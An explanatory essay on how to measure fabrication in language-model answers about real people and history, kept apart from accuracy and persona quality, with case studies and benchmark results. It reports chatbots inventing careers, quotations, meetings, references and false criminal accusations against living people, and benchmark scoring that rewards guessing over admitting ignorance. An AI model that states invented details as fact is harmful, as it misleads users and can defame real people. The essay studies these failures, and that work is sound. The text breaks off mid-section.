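# Fabrication in language-model answers about real people and history: how to measure it apart from factual accuracy and persona quality

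## Accuracy, persona quality and fabrication as three separate questions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about real people and past events, often in the voice of the person concerned. The speaker that a developer or user has told the model to imitate, whether real or imagined, is called a persona. An answer can be mostly correct and sound convincing but still contain a meeting, quotation or job that never existed. Making up such details is fabrication. Getting the date of a real event wrong and sounding unlike the person are separate faults, though one conversation can contain all three.

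In June 2023, the American newspaper Education Week published Alyson Klein's interview with a chatbot version of Barack Obama about his record on schools. Klein had covered federal school policy for the paper from 2006 to early 2019, including both of Obama's terms, and had spoken many times to both of his education secretaries, so she knew the answers. Klein (2023) printed the exchange in *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President's Education Record* and concluded that the bot got a few facts right and far more wrong. She disclosed that she had written some of the questions to trick it.

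The bot ran on Character.AI, a site where people chat with simulated characters. In a second article, Klein (2023) credited it with getting the basics right: it defended Arne Duncan as a good choice for education secretary and opposed vouchers for private schools. But it got details of Duncan's career wrong. It first said he was a former teacher. When Klein asked whether he had taught in a public school, the bot backed away from that claim and said he had led a network of charter schools in Chicago and had taught adult education and perhaps some night classes. Duncan had in fact run the city's public school district, and the bot had made up the charter network and the evening teaching.

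Klein then asked why Obama had opposed the Every Student Succeeds Act, the 2015 law that returned much control over schools to the states. Obama had signed that law and praised it. The bot gave reasons for the opposition anyway, then added that Congress had the votes to override a veto and that Obama was disappointed when he signed. Congress did have the votes, but the bot made up Obama's disappointment.

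The replies were passable as conversation. They included a compliment on the reporter's question, admissions of mistakes and the phrase "you win some, you lose some". The opinions were much less like Obama's. According to one answer, he had been too hands-off with Race to the Top, his administration's grant competition for states. According to the next, he had gone too far and dictated standards from Washington. Klein immediately objected that he would never have said the latter in office. She was most surprised that the bot was more likely to repeat Obama's critics than Obama himself.

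This was one conversation with one bot, and the models of 2023 are long out of date, so the interview doesn't show how often current systems go wrong. It is useful because a single transcript contains several kinds of failure, which a verdict like "it got a lot wrong" doesn't distinguish.

### What each question measures

Factual accuracy measures how much of an answer is true. A checker splits the answer into checkable claims, which are single statements that a historical record could confirm or refute. Each claim is then compared with an evidence set, which consists of the sources the checker chose before scoring. The accuracy score is the share of checkable claims that the evidence set confirms.

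Persona quality is how closely a model sounds and reasons like the person it portrays. It includes character, views and the limits of what the person could have known, as well as style. A bot with Obama's manner but his critics' opinions does well on style and badly on views.

The fabrication rate is the share of checkable claims that are invented details, such as Duncan's charter network. Some studies instead count the share of answers with at least one invented detail. Giving the wrong year for a real election is an error but not a fabrication, because it distorts a real event without inventing anything.

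Two chatbots can have the same factual accuracy but different fabrication rates. Suppose each gives an answer with 20 checkable claims, and the evidence set confirms 18 claims in each answer. The first chatbot's two errors are wrong years for real elections, while the second's are private meetings that never happened. Both have a factual accuracy of 90%, but the fabrication rate is zero for the first and 10% for the second. A reader who looks up the elections will find them and can correct the years, but one who looks for the meetings will find nothing and may well assume there is a gap in the archives.

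Persona quality can vary independently of accuracy and fabrication, and staying in character can do damage even when every statement is true. In January 2025 a user of SchoolAI, a company that supplies chatbots to schools, tried its Anne Frank character and posted the results. According to SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), the company had given the bot strict instructions to keep replies short and stay in character. Asked who had killed her, the bot replied that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then talked about building a better future. What it said was accurate and not invented, but it left out the Nazis. SchoolAI then changed the instructions so that its historical characters add a note of context outside the role. None of the three measures would have detected the omission, because they all score what an answer contains.

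### How a model produces text and takes on a persona

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *w₁* to *wₙ*, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

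P(*w₁*, …, *wₙ* | *q*) = P(*w₁* | *q*) × P(*w₂* | *q*, *w₁*) × … × P(*wₙ* | *q*, *w₁*, …, *wₙ₋₁*)

Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing, adjusting its parameters until it assigns high probability to what people wrote. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. No term in the model's probability calculation represents truth. The model produces true statements on well-documented subjects because training has made those statements probable.

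Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Klein that a model does not absorb everything in its training data equally well. He said that when it has too little material on a character, it falls back on what other people said, which in the Obama bot's case meant the critics. The contradictions did not surprise him either, since anyone who makes things up has trouble keeping the story straight.

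Developers have several ways of giving a model a persona, and they often combine them. The easiest is to put an instruction before the user's question that names the person the model should play and perhaps summarises that person's life. Developers can also add a few sample exchanges in the right voice, which the model tends to imitate. Both methods work on an already trained model without changing its weights, so the model relies on what it learned in training for anything the prompt does not mention.

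Fine-tuning does change those numbers. The developer continues training a finished model on the person's letters, speeches or books. This can bring the style much closer to the person's, but it doesn't guarantee that the facts are right, because the model is still learning what is probable, now from a smaller and more personal set of texts.

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for each question and gives the model the passages it finds, so the model can answer from them. The documents need not be historical. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes simulated pupils whose software stores records and summaries of their earlier exercises and retrieves the relevant ones before the next answer.

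The most laborious approach is to train a new model from scratch only on old texts, such as those written no later than 1900. Such a model cannot reveal facts about television, because its training data contains no text about television. However, it has far less text to learn from, and it can still invent events from before the cut-off, such as a dinner party in 1850.

### Character-LLM

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early research system, fine-tuned a separate model for each of nine characters. Seven were historical figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Newton and Martin Luther King, and two came from the Harry Potter books. The researchers gave each figure's Wikipedia page to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and had it list scenes that were likely to have happened at each stage of the figure's life. GPT-3.5 then expanded each scene into a script with dialogue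 and the figure's private thoughts. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA 7B, on about 1,600 of these scenes per figure, some 750,000 words. The training data included little of what the historical figures had themselves written or said.

The paper describes the scenes as grounded in fact and also as having "manufactured details". Both descriptions are fair, because the outline of each scene came from an encyclopedia and a language model wrote the conversation. The training material therefore included invented conversation by design.

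The researchers tested their models by putting 857 single questions and 450 longer interviews to the nine characters, with ChatGPT as an interviewer that pressed for detail whenever an answer was evasive. GPT-3.5 then graded the replies on a seven-point scale for values, personality, memory of the character's life, stability over a long conversation, and "hallucination". Hallucination usually means false content in a model's output, but Shao and colleagues used it for knowledge that the character could not have had. In their example, Beethoven is asked how to write a sorting program in Python. A model without special preparation answered. A model that had also trained on a small set of scenes (fewer than 100 per character) in which the character is baffled by such things said it did not understand. On most scores, the trained models beat two others of the same size that worked from a written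 description of the character, and they came close to ChatGPT, though they did less well on values.

One sample answer shows what these scores could miss. Asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven wrote that his mother had helped him in his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother lived in Bonn and died there in 1787, five years before her son settled in Vienna. The researchers singled out this reply for praise because its memories of a brutal father sounded to them more like a real person talking than ChatGPT's answer, which stayed close to Wikipedia. They were judging the quality of the performance, and on that measure the reply probably was better.

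### Where such systems are in use

Museums have since begun using AI personas outside the laboratory. An AI Theodore Roosevelt went on show in July 2026 at the new presidential library in North Dakota (blooloop, *AI-powered Theodore Roosevelt to debut in new presidential library*, 2026). Until 1 November 2026, visitors to Leeds Castle in Kent could talk to Eleanor of Castile, the thirteenth-century queen who once owned it. Bouchard and Prichard (2026), in *Creating an AI experience at Leeds Castle*, explain that the avatar drew on exhibition texts and a knowledge base assembled by the curators. For questions outside that material, it used wider web knowledge, at some risk to accuracy. They name "false authority" as the biggest ethical danger, because an AI can sound certain where scholars have little or no evidence. The castle's own publicity, *Bringing Eleanor of Castile to Life* (2026),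 instead describes the avatar as "honest about its limits" whenever a question goes beyond the core data. Neither account gives a count of errors, so readers cannot tell which is more accurate.

Teachers build chatbot characters for pupils to question. In *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?*, Klein (2025) tried an Agatha Christie chatbot made with the MagicSchool platform. It told her that Christie wrote her first detective novel on a dare from her sister. When a teacher asked for its favourite Marvel film, it declined to name one, saying the films came after Christie's time. That refusal is evidence of good persona quality, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would invent an episode from Christie's own lifetime.

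Companion apps, where people talk to characters for company or amusement, usually have no curator or teacher overseeing the conversations. Character.AI is still the familiar example, and the experts Klein consulted in 2025 thought the school platforms tended to be better. At the time of the Obama interview, the site carried the warning "Everything characters say is made up!" Because this warning covers every statement, it does little to help users tell which ones are actually made up.

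Politicians have begun to use AI personas of themselves. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described American firms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Ace Parsi, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his team was texting voters with chatbots.

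The Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself in August 2025. His article *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology* says that he and a local start-up began with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and added his speeches, his positions, his usual answers to constituents' problems and a synthetic copy of his voice. A PoliticsHome reporter spent an hour with it on launch day. *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* reports that it mostly kept to the party line, but also wrote a dating profile for a married man with children when asked.

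Its answer on Iraq is harder to classify. The bot said that Tony Blair's decision to go to war had divided Labour, damaged public trust and made the party more cautious about intervening abroad. This is a common opinion about the history, and one a Labour MP might well express. But Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He told PoliticsHome that the bot was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had fed it. That may be so, but a constituent would still have heard, in his voice, an opinion he had never put on record. He later restricted the bot so that it responded only to key phrases.

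## What counts as an invented detail

A checker gives each checkable claim one of four verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence set confirms it. It is distorted if it gives a wrong value for something real. It is invented if it states as fact a meeting, quotation, office, seat or other particular that the record shows never existed. It is undecided if the checker finds no source for it but the surviving record has too many gaps to rule it out.

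William Gladstone, four times prime minister of Britain between 1868 and 1894, is a convenient example because his public life left unusually full records.

| Kind of claim | Supported | Distorted | Invented | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | He first became prime minister in 1868 | He first became prime minister in 1866 | He began a fifth term as prime minister in 1896 | He privately resolved in May 1867 to lead his party |
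| Quotation | "I will back the masses against the classes", Liverpool, 1886 | The same words, placed in a speech of 1876 | A line from the Liverpool speech that no report of it contains | A remark to his wife over breakfast |
| Meeting | He called on Charles Darwin in 1877 | He called on Darwin in 1871 | He met Edmund Burke, who died twelve years before Gladstone's birth | He chatted with a stranger on a train |
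| Office | He became Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1852 | He became Chancellor in 1850 | He served as Foreign Secretary | He told a friend he would have liked the Foreign Office |
| Constituency | He sat for Newark from 1832 | He sat for Newark from 1835 | He sat for Bristol | He once thought of standing for Bristol |

The hardest distinction is between distorted and invented details. The checker sets aside the date, the place and any numbers in the claim, then checks the records for the rest. Gladstone appears in the election returns as MP for Newark, so a wrong year for that seat is a distortion. No returns list him as MP for Bristol, so that seat is an invention, even though Bristol was a real constituency. Details attached to an invention, such as the date of a meeting that never took place, also count as invented.

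Gladstone's candidacy in Manchester is a hard case for this rule. Conservatives there nominated him in 1837 without his agreement, and he lost. A claim that he represented Manchester in Parliament is therefore close to something true, but it still counts as invented because he never held the seat. A claim that he stood there in 1835 would get only the year wrong.

Other disputes are about precision. Gladstone won Newark in December 1832, but the new Parliament first met in January 1833, so either year is a defensible start date for his time in the Commons. Before scoring, the checker has to choose a convention and decide how much rounding to allow. In *HALoGEN*, a large test of false statements by 14 language models, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) dealt with conflicting sources by naming a single "source of truth" for each task. They accept that a different source could lead to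 a different verdict.

### Closed and open records

When a search finds no support for a claim, the checker can call it invented only if they know that a true claim would have left a trace in the records searched. A record complete enough for that is a closed record. Election returns name every member for Bristol, so Gladstone's absence from them disproves the claim that he sat there. Lists of office-holders can likewise disprove a claim that someone held office at the Foreign Office. Dates of birth and death can rule out a meeting even if nobody wrote down where either person went.

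People burn letters, and nobody writes down most conversations, so a checker usually can't disprove a claim about someone's private life, however unlikely it sounds, unless it conflicts with something known. For example, Gladstone kept a diary for some seventy years. If a model's answer includes a dinner with a bishop in London on an evening when Gladstone recorded being at home in Wales, the dinner didn't happen. The claim stays undecided if the diary simply doesn't mention the bishop.

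How checkers treat a claim they can't find a source for can change a model's results a great deal. Those who take every missing source as disproof will count too many inventions, and those who assume every record is incomplete will miss most of them. Checkers can often decide from the wording of the claim. "He told the Commons on 8 April 1886" can be checked against reports of that day's debate, while "he once told a friend" doesn't point to any record they could check.

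### Why quotations need their own rule

A single test for existence doesn't work for quotations, because an answer can attribute real words to the wrong person or get the right speaker's words wrong. Quotations differ in this way from offices and criminal convictions, which don't exist apart from the person who held or received them.

A quotation is supported if a source attributes the same words to the same speaker. A paraphrase without quotation marks only has to match the meaning, so "Gladstone argued that Ireland needed its own parliament" is supported if he argued that in any words. Inside quotation marks, the wording is also part of the claim, so even a fair paraphrase is a distortion. If the quoted words reverse what he said, the checker should treat them as a new quotation and look for a source. Honest reports of an older speech, such as one of Gladstone's, can differ in wording,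 and the checker should count any of them as exact. Full official reports of Commons debates began only in 1909, and earlier volumes drew heavily on newspapers.

Old misattributions are awkward because a model may have learned them from thousands of pages. Evelyn Beatrice Hall, not Voltaire, wrote "I will defend to the death your right to say it", in a 1906 book about him, to sum up his attitude. A model that credits Voltaire attributes real words to the wrong author, so the claim is distorted. The greater danger is that the checker marks it as supported, because a quick search finds many pages that agree. An evidence set for quotations therefore needs a source that traces them to their first appearance.

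Some quotations can't be traced to anyone. Such a quotation counts as invented if the model placed it in a speech that survives in full, and as undecided if the model named no occasion for it. This rule surely misses some made-up quotations, but the alternative is to declare that a person never said something merely because nobody can find a record of it.

### Meetings between people who never overlapped

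The four verdicts describe how a claim compares with the record. Ravichander and colleagues also sorted errors by their likely origin in the training data. Type A errors are failures of recall, in which the data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. Type B errors come from a false statement in the data, or from a true one that the model took out of context. Type C errors are what they call fabrication, in which the data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one and the model over-generalised.

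When asked about US senators' education, Llama models often named the wrong college even though the right one was in C4, a large collection of web text used as a stand-in for their training data. These were Type A errors. Type B errors were more common in answers about software. Of 29 non-existent code packages that Llama-3 70B recommended, 21 appeared in C4, some as names that made sense only inside one programmer's project.

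For their history task, the researchers listed 400 notable people, drew 1,500 pairs whose lives did not overlap, and asked each model to describe the pair's "famous meeting". Any meeting a model described was therefore invented. One prompt paired Friedrich Nietzsche with James Watt, who died in 1819, 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The correct response was to deny the meeting or decline to answer. Another language model, Llama-2 70B, judged the replies, and its judgements matched human ones in 83% of a sample of 100.

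GPT-4 accepted 0% of the meetings, to the nearest per cent, and GPT-3.5 accepted 4%. Mistral 7B accepted 68% and Alpaca 7B 87%. Model size did not predict acceptance well, since Llama-2 13B accepted 27% while both the smaller and the larger Llama-2 models accepted 0%. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date. The task was also easy in one respect, because the two people's birth and death dates are enough to answer every question. Questions about two politicians who lived in the same city but never met would be harder, and HALoGEN has no such pairs.

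The same GPT-4 did much worse when asked for references than when asked about meetings. The researchers gave it false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, and asked it for supporting references. It supplied references for 48% of the prompts, and on average a third of the titles in those replies were missing from a large index of scientific papers.

The researchers then traced 100 invented meetings from each of three models. They counted a meeting as Type A when the training text gave both people's dates alongside their names, as Type B when both names occurred in one document, and as Type C when either person's dates were missing. The names rarely occurred together, so the models had probably not copied the meetings. A meeting with Watt can be a Type A error, because the training text gave the dates that rule it out, but it is still an invented detail. Counting only Type C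 errors would therefore understate how much the models made up.

### MirageBench and the limits of three facts

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested models for a related kind of fabrication, making up details about their own users. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users. For each user, the model receives three facts, typically a job and a hobby or two, and performs six tasks, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday gift. Claude Opus 4.7 then gave each of the 143,616 resulting claims one of four labels. The examples below are about an imaginary software engineer who goes rock climbing.

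| Label | Basis for the claim | Example | Mean share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | "You climb" | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step beyond it | "You enjoy physical challenges" | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | What people of that job or group are supposedly like | "Your flat is modern and functional" | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Nothing the user said | "You keep a few plants by the window" | 31.1% |

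Sun and colleagues call stereotyped and fabricated claims together "over-inference". The over-inference rate averaged 41.6% across 12 models, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small Qwen3-8B. It varied more by task than by model: it was 27.0% for birthday gifts, which a model can base on a stated hobby, and 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home. Letters of recommendation had the highest share of outright fabrication, at 40.4%, because they need achievements and the three facts included none.

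These percentages measure how often the model made claims without grounds, which differs from fabrication in the historical sense. The judge assigned its labels from the three facts alone, so a claim that matched the user's full profile still counted as fabricated if those facts gave no basis for it. If a prompt contained three facts about Gladstone and the model added that he went to Eton, MirageBench would label the addition fabricated, but a historian would mark it supported, because the model had learned it in training. Many of the claims MirageBench labels fabricated would be undecided if the users were real people. Its labels are useful for assessing answers about private individuals with no public record.

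A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with the judge on 89.8% of them. The models' self-assessments were less reliable. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge gave it the highest. Across all 12 models, the judge tended to find more over-inference in those that reported less (a rank correlation of −0.60), but with so few models the true relationship could be close to zero.

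### Three things that resemble fabrication

If a Gladstone persona says that Queen Victoria died in January 1901, the date is correct, but Gladstone died in 1898 and could not have known it. The claim is supported, so the fault belongs under persona quality. The hallucination score that Shao and colleagues used counts such slips, so it does not measure how often their models made up events.

Personas also have to answer questions that the real person never faced. A Gladstone persona asked whether governments should tax robots might reason from his lifelong dislike of public extravagance. No document could confirm or refute the resulting opinion, so it is not a checkable claim and gets no verdict. Whether the opinion follows from views Gladstone held is again a matter of persona quality. If the persona adds that he made the same point in his 1853 Budget speech, that is a checkable claim, and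 the checker should look it up.

The distinction is harder to apply when the person is alive. A constituent could fairly take the Iraq answer from Mark Sewards's chatbot as a report of what the MP thinks. The answer would then be a checkable claim about his views, but whether it is true remains undecided, since he may well hold that opinion privately.

Openly marked speculation is harder to classify, and some scholars want more of it. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to suggest what might fill gaps in archives. They build on the work of Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies who uses storytelling within the limits of the evidence to reconstruct lives that the records of slavery left out. The argument for this is that powerful people decided whose papers to keep, so a historian who writes only about well-documented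 lives repeats their choices. Reading archival fragments on a large scale takes more labour than historians have, but a model could suggest several possible events for each gap for a scholar to weigh.

To test how well models do this, the researchers used a collection of Black writing, much of it previously hard to obtain. They removed documents that one family of open models had probably seen in training and had OpenAI's o3 build timelines for 156 obscure people. Then they hid one event at a time and asked other models to fill it in from the rest of the timeline. A program marked an answer correct if its story was similar enough to the hidden event, using a threshold based on one person's judgements.

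GPT-5-chat had the best result, 59.7%, and most models stayed below 50%. The models averaged 44.8% for events about a person's role, such as a job, but only 24.9% for thoughts and opinions, which a persona speaking in the first person would probably supply most freely.

Even at the best score, four guesses in ten are wrong, and a "correct" guess may still contain a wrong name or date. When the gap is real, there is also no hidden event to check the guess against. Sui and colleagues say future work needs ethical safeguards and a way to track where each statement came from, to avoid "compounding archival violence". This would happen if someone the archive had already wronged also acquired a false biography.

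Speculation is not an invented detail if the reader can recognise it as speculation, because nobody has stated it as fact. But each speculative sentence needs its own label. If someone copies the sentence without the label, a checker can often only mark it "undecided", because the lack of evidence that led to the speculation also prevents anyone from disproving it. This seems to me the more serious objection to the method.

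### Inventions about living people

In August 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a child abuser who had confessed in court, a fraudster who preyed on widows, and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. It also gave out his home address and phone number. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, report that the contact details appeared in the same generated text as the accusations. The Decoder describes the address as his own. The crimes were also real, but heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the culprits were defendants in cases Bernklau had covered.

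The trials took place, but Bernklau was never charged, so the charge and the confession are inventions. Magnussen and Böhme list eight ways generated text can be wrong about a person: fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. This looks mainly like an error of role, because the answer presented the reporter as the accused. A reader who checked the address would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest.

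The Decoder later got an accurate answer from Copilot, which was that an AI system had falsely labelled the journalist a criminal. But the remedy Magnussen and Böhme describe is a filter that stopped Copilot from using his name at all. They call it a quick fix and point out that it could keep readers and employers from finding a journalist's work.

A fabricated answer about the American senator Marsha Blackburn contained much less truth. Google's Gemma, a family of models that developers can download, was asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. Blackburn (2025) quoted the reply in a letter to Google's chief executive. According to the reply, a state trooper had alleged during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate that she pressed him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. The reply also included links to news articles.

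Blackburn did run for that senate, but in 1998, so the campaign year is distorted. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi native Marsha Blackburn wins GOP nomination for Tennessee governor* (2026) gives her term there as 1999 to 2003, which is consistent with a 1998 campaign. The trooper, the accusation and the articles are invented, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google’s AI*, accepts that no such accusation exists, although he disputes most of her conclusions.

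Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. It said non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Accuses Model*. Blackburn saw political bias against conservatives and wanted Google to shut its models down. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), her office argued that the harm was avoidable because Google's main model, Gemini, did not make up an accusation when asked the same question. Gemini's response is decent evidence that a model can handle this question properly, but it isn't evidence of bias, which would require comparable questions about politicians of both parties.

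Developers kept their access to Gemma throughout. Google released a new generation, Gemma 4, in April 2026 and invited people in its announcement to try it in AI Studio.

Blackburn's letter also mentioned the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Gemma had falsely claimed that he had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him. Starbuck sued Google, and on 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026) but did not settle the new legal questions it raises. One of these concerns Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI, according to Claims Journal (2026). He said he learned this from the chatbot itself, whose false statements are the subject of the case.

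The person quoted can also be an invented detail. In a post that Techdirt republished in June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, listed five supposed EFF experts whom the website News-USA Today had quoted within two months. None of them exists. The EFF has a complete list of its own staff, so it could show that both the experts and their quotations were invented, but a reader who came across "Sarah Chen of the EFF" would have had little reason to check. On 9 June the site published another article, which quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director. The post does not establish whether the site used AI to write the articles.

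## Why language models invent details about people and events

A question such as "When did he enter Parliament?" calls for a year, and a language model can supply one whether or not it learned the correct year in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

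Three chatbots also got the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation wrong. Each gave a title that would suit a computer scientist, along with the wrong year. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, while Llama named MIT and DeepSeek named Harvard. A wrong birthday distorts a real date, but the title "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" is an invented detail, because Kalai never wrote a dissertation by that name. The paper's theory counts both as errors, so it explains why models state falsehoods in general, and only indirectly why some of those falsehoods are inventions.

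Some questions may be more likely than others to produce a made-up answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that for certain kinds of fact, a model can get from a name to an answer by applying roughly the same mathematical operation to any name, so it can produce an answer even for a name that never appeared in training. Where no single operation fits, the model depends more on what it learned about the particular person or thing, and it may be more likely to decline. This hypothesis covers one class of errors, and the researchers set out to test it with made-up names.

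### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues begin with the base model, the product of the first stage of training, before developers teach it to hold a conversation. Their best-known result concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. The usual example is a person's birthday. Nothing else about the person reveals the date, so if it wasn't in the training data, the model can only guess.

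Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. Facts that appear once make up 20% of the statements, a share that Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern somebody new. A model that says "I don't know" no more often than its training text does must guess for those people, and each guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. It would therefore get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

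The model makes these errors about people who never appeared in the training text. It may well have memorised the two birthdays that appeared once, but the number of people mentioned only once indicates how many others the text left out.

For large training sets, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

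Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the number of wrong answers available for each question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in its training text. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so at least about 18% of the answers are wrong if *δ* is zero. With only a thousand statements, the third term is larger than 1 and the formula gives no useful lower bound, so the ten-statement example illustrates only the reasoning behind the theorem.

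Kalai and colleagues' proof treats the base model as a classifier, which labels an answer "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability and "invalid" otherwise. They show that the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies them, apart from small corrections. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the classifier does little better than a coin toss, so nearly all the written answers will be wrong.

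Ordinary training keeps the mismatch *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its training score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model can escape the bound on errors by letting this mismatch grow. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which few members of the public use.

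The assumption that facts are arbitrary also limits how well the theorem applies to biography. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), reached a similar bound without allowing for questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier paper assumed all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. But political careers follow patterns. A Victorian who became Chancellor of the Exchequer had almost certainly sat in Parliament first, so a model can guess offices better than birthdays. These patterns also make its wrong guesses harder to spot.

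### Why guessing survives further training

In the later stages of training, developers could in principle teach the model to decline whenever it would have to guess. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests of AI systems discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a passable answer that contains made-up content.

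*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave answers that matched the description of the person or thing they were asked about 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its answers and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. The two models would tie if ranked by correct answers alone, but not under a scoring rule that gives credit for abstaining.

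Arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules. Kalai and colleagues only infer that the rules cause finished chatbots to invent things, since they do not compare models trained under different marking schemes. Developers also train for more than exam scores. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that, according to the technical report for Google's Gemma 2 models, training on examples of refusals improved their factuality. Such training has to use something inside the model that separates questions it can answer from those it cannot.

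### Familiar and half-familiar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for that mechanism in two small Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to search for signals that were active for one group of names and inactive for the other.

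The researchers found both kinds of signal. One responded to Michael Jordan, LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Michael Joordan", a player called Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". Both signals worked across all four subjects, not just sport or music.

To test whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues altered them artificially and asked 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question, and removing it from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model supply facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. These results show that the signals influence whether a model answers, but the models tested were small, and the effects were weaker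 in the larger ones among them.

The signals the researchers found in the base model also worked in the chat version, so training a model to decline seems to reuse its existing ability to recognise names. But the model's own reports of which names it recognises are unreliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of internal "can't answer" features is active unless something suppresses them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, but the made-up name Michael Batkin does not, so Claude says that it has no information about him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

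The same thing can happen without any interference. According to Anthropic, when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the recognition alone can be enough to suppress "I don't know", and Claude gives a plausible answer instead. In one example, Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous image-recognition paper that other people had written. It declined when asked about a less famous researcher. Weakening the "known answer" features eventually made Claude decline the Karpathy question too. The paper is real, so the answer was a misattribution, but the same failure could just as easily produce an invented title.

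This would be a particular danger with minor historical figures. A Victorian backbencher's name may appear in hundreds of election tables and lists of members, while almost nothing about his friendships survives. A model asked about his friends would recognize his name but lack the answer. None of these experiments tested such people, and Ferrando and colleagues excluded half-known names. The evidence on half-known names comes from a few examples in one model, traced with a method that Anthropic says captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

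Later work has covered more models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models and measured which way each was leaning just before it wrote its first word. Their measure is a difference between two scores:

*Δ* = (highest score of any token that would begin an answer) − (highest score of any token that would begin an "I don't know")

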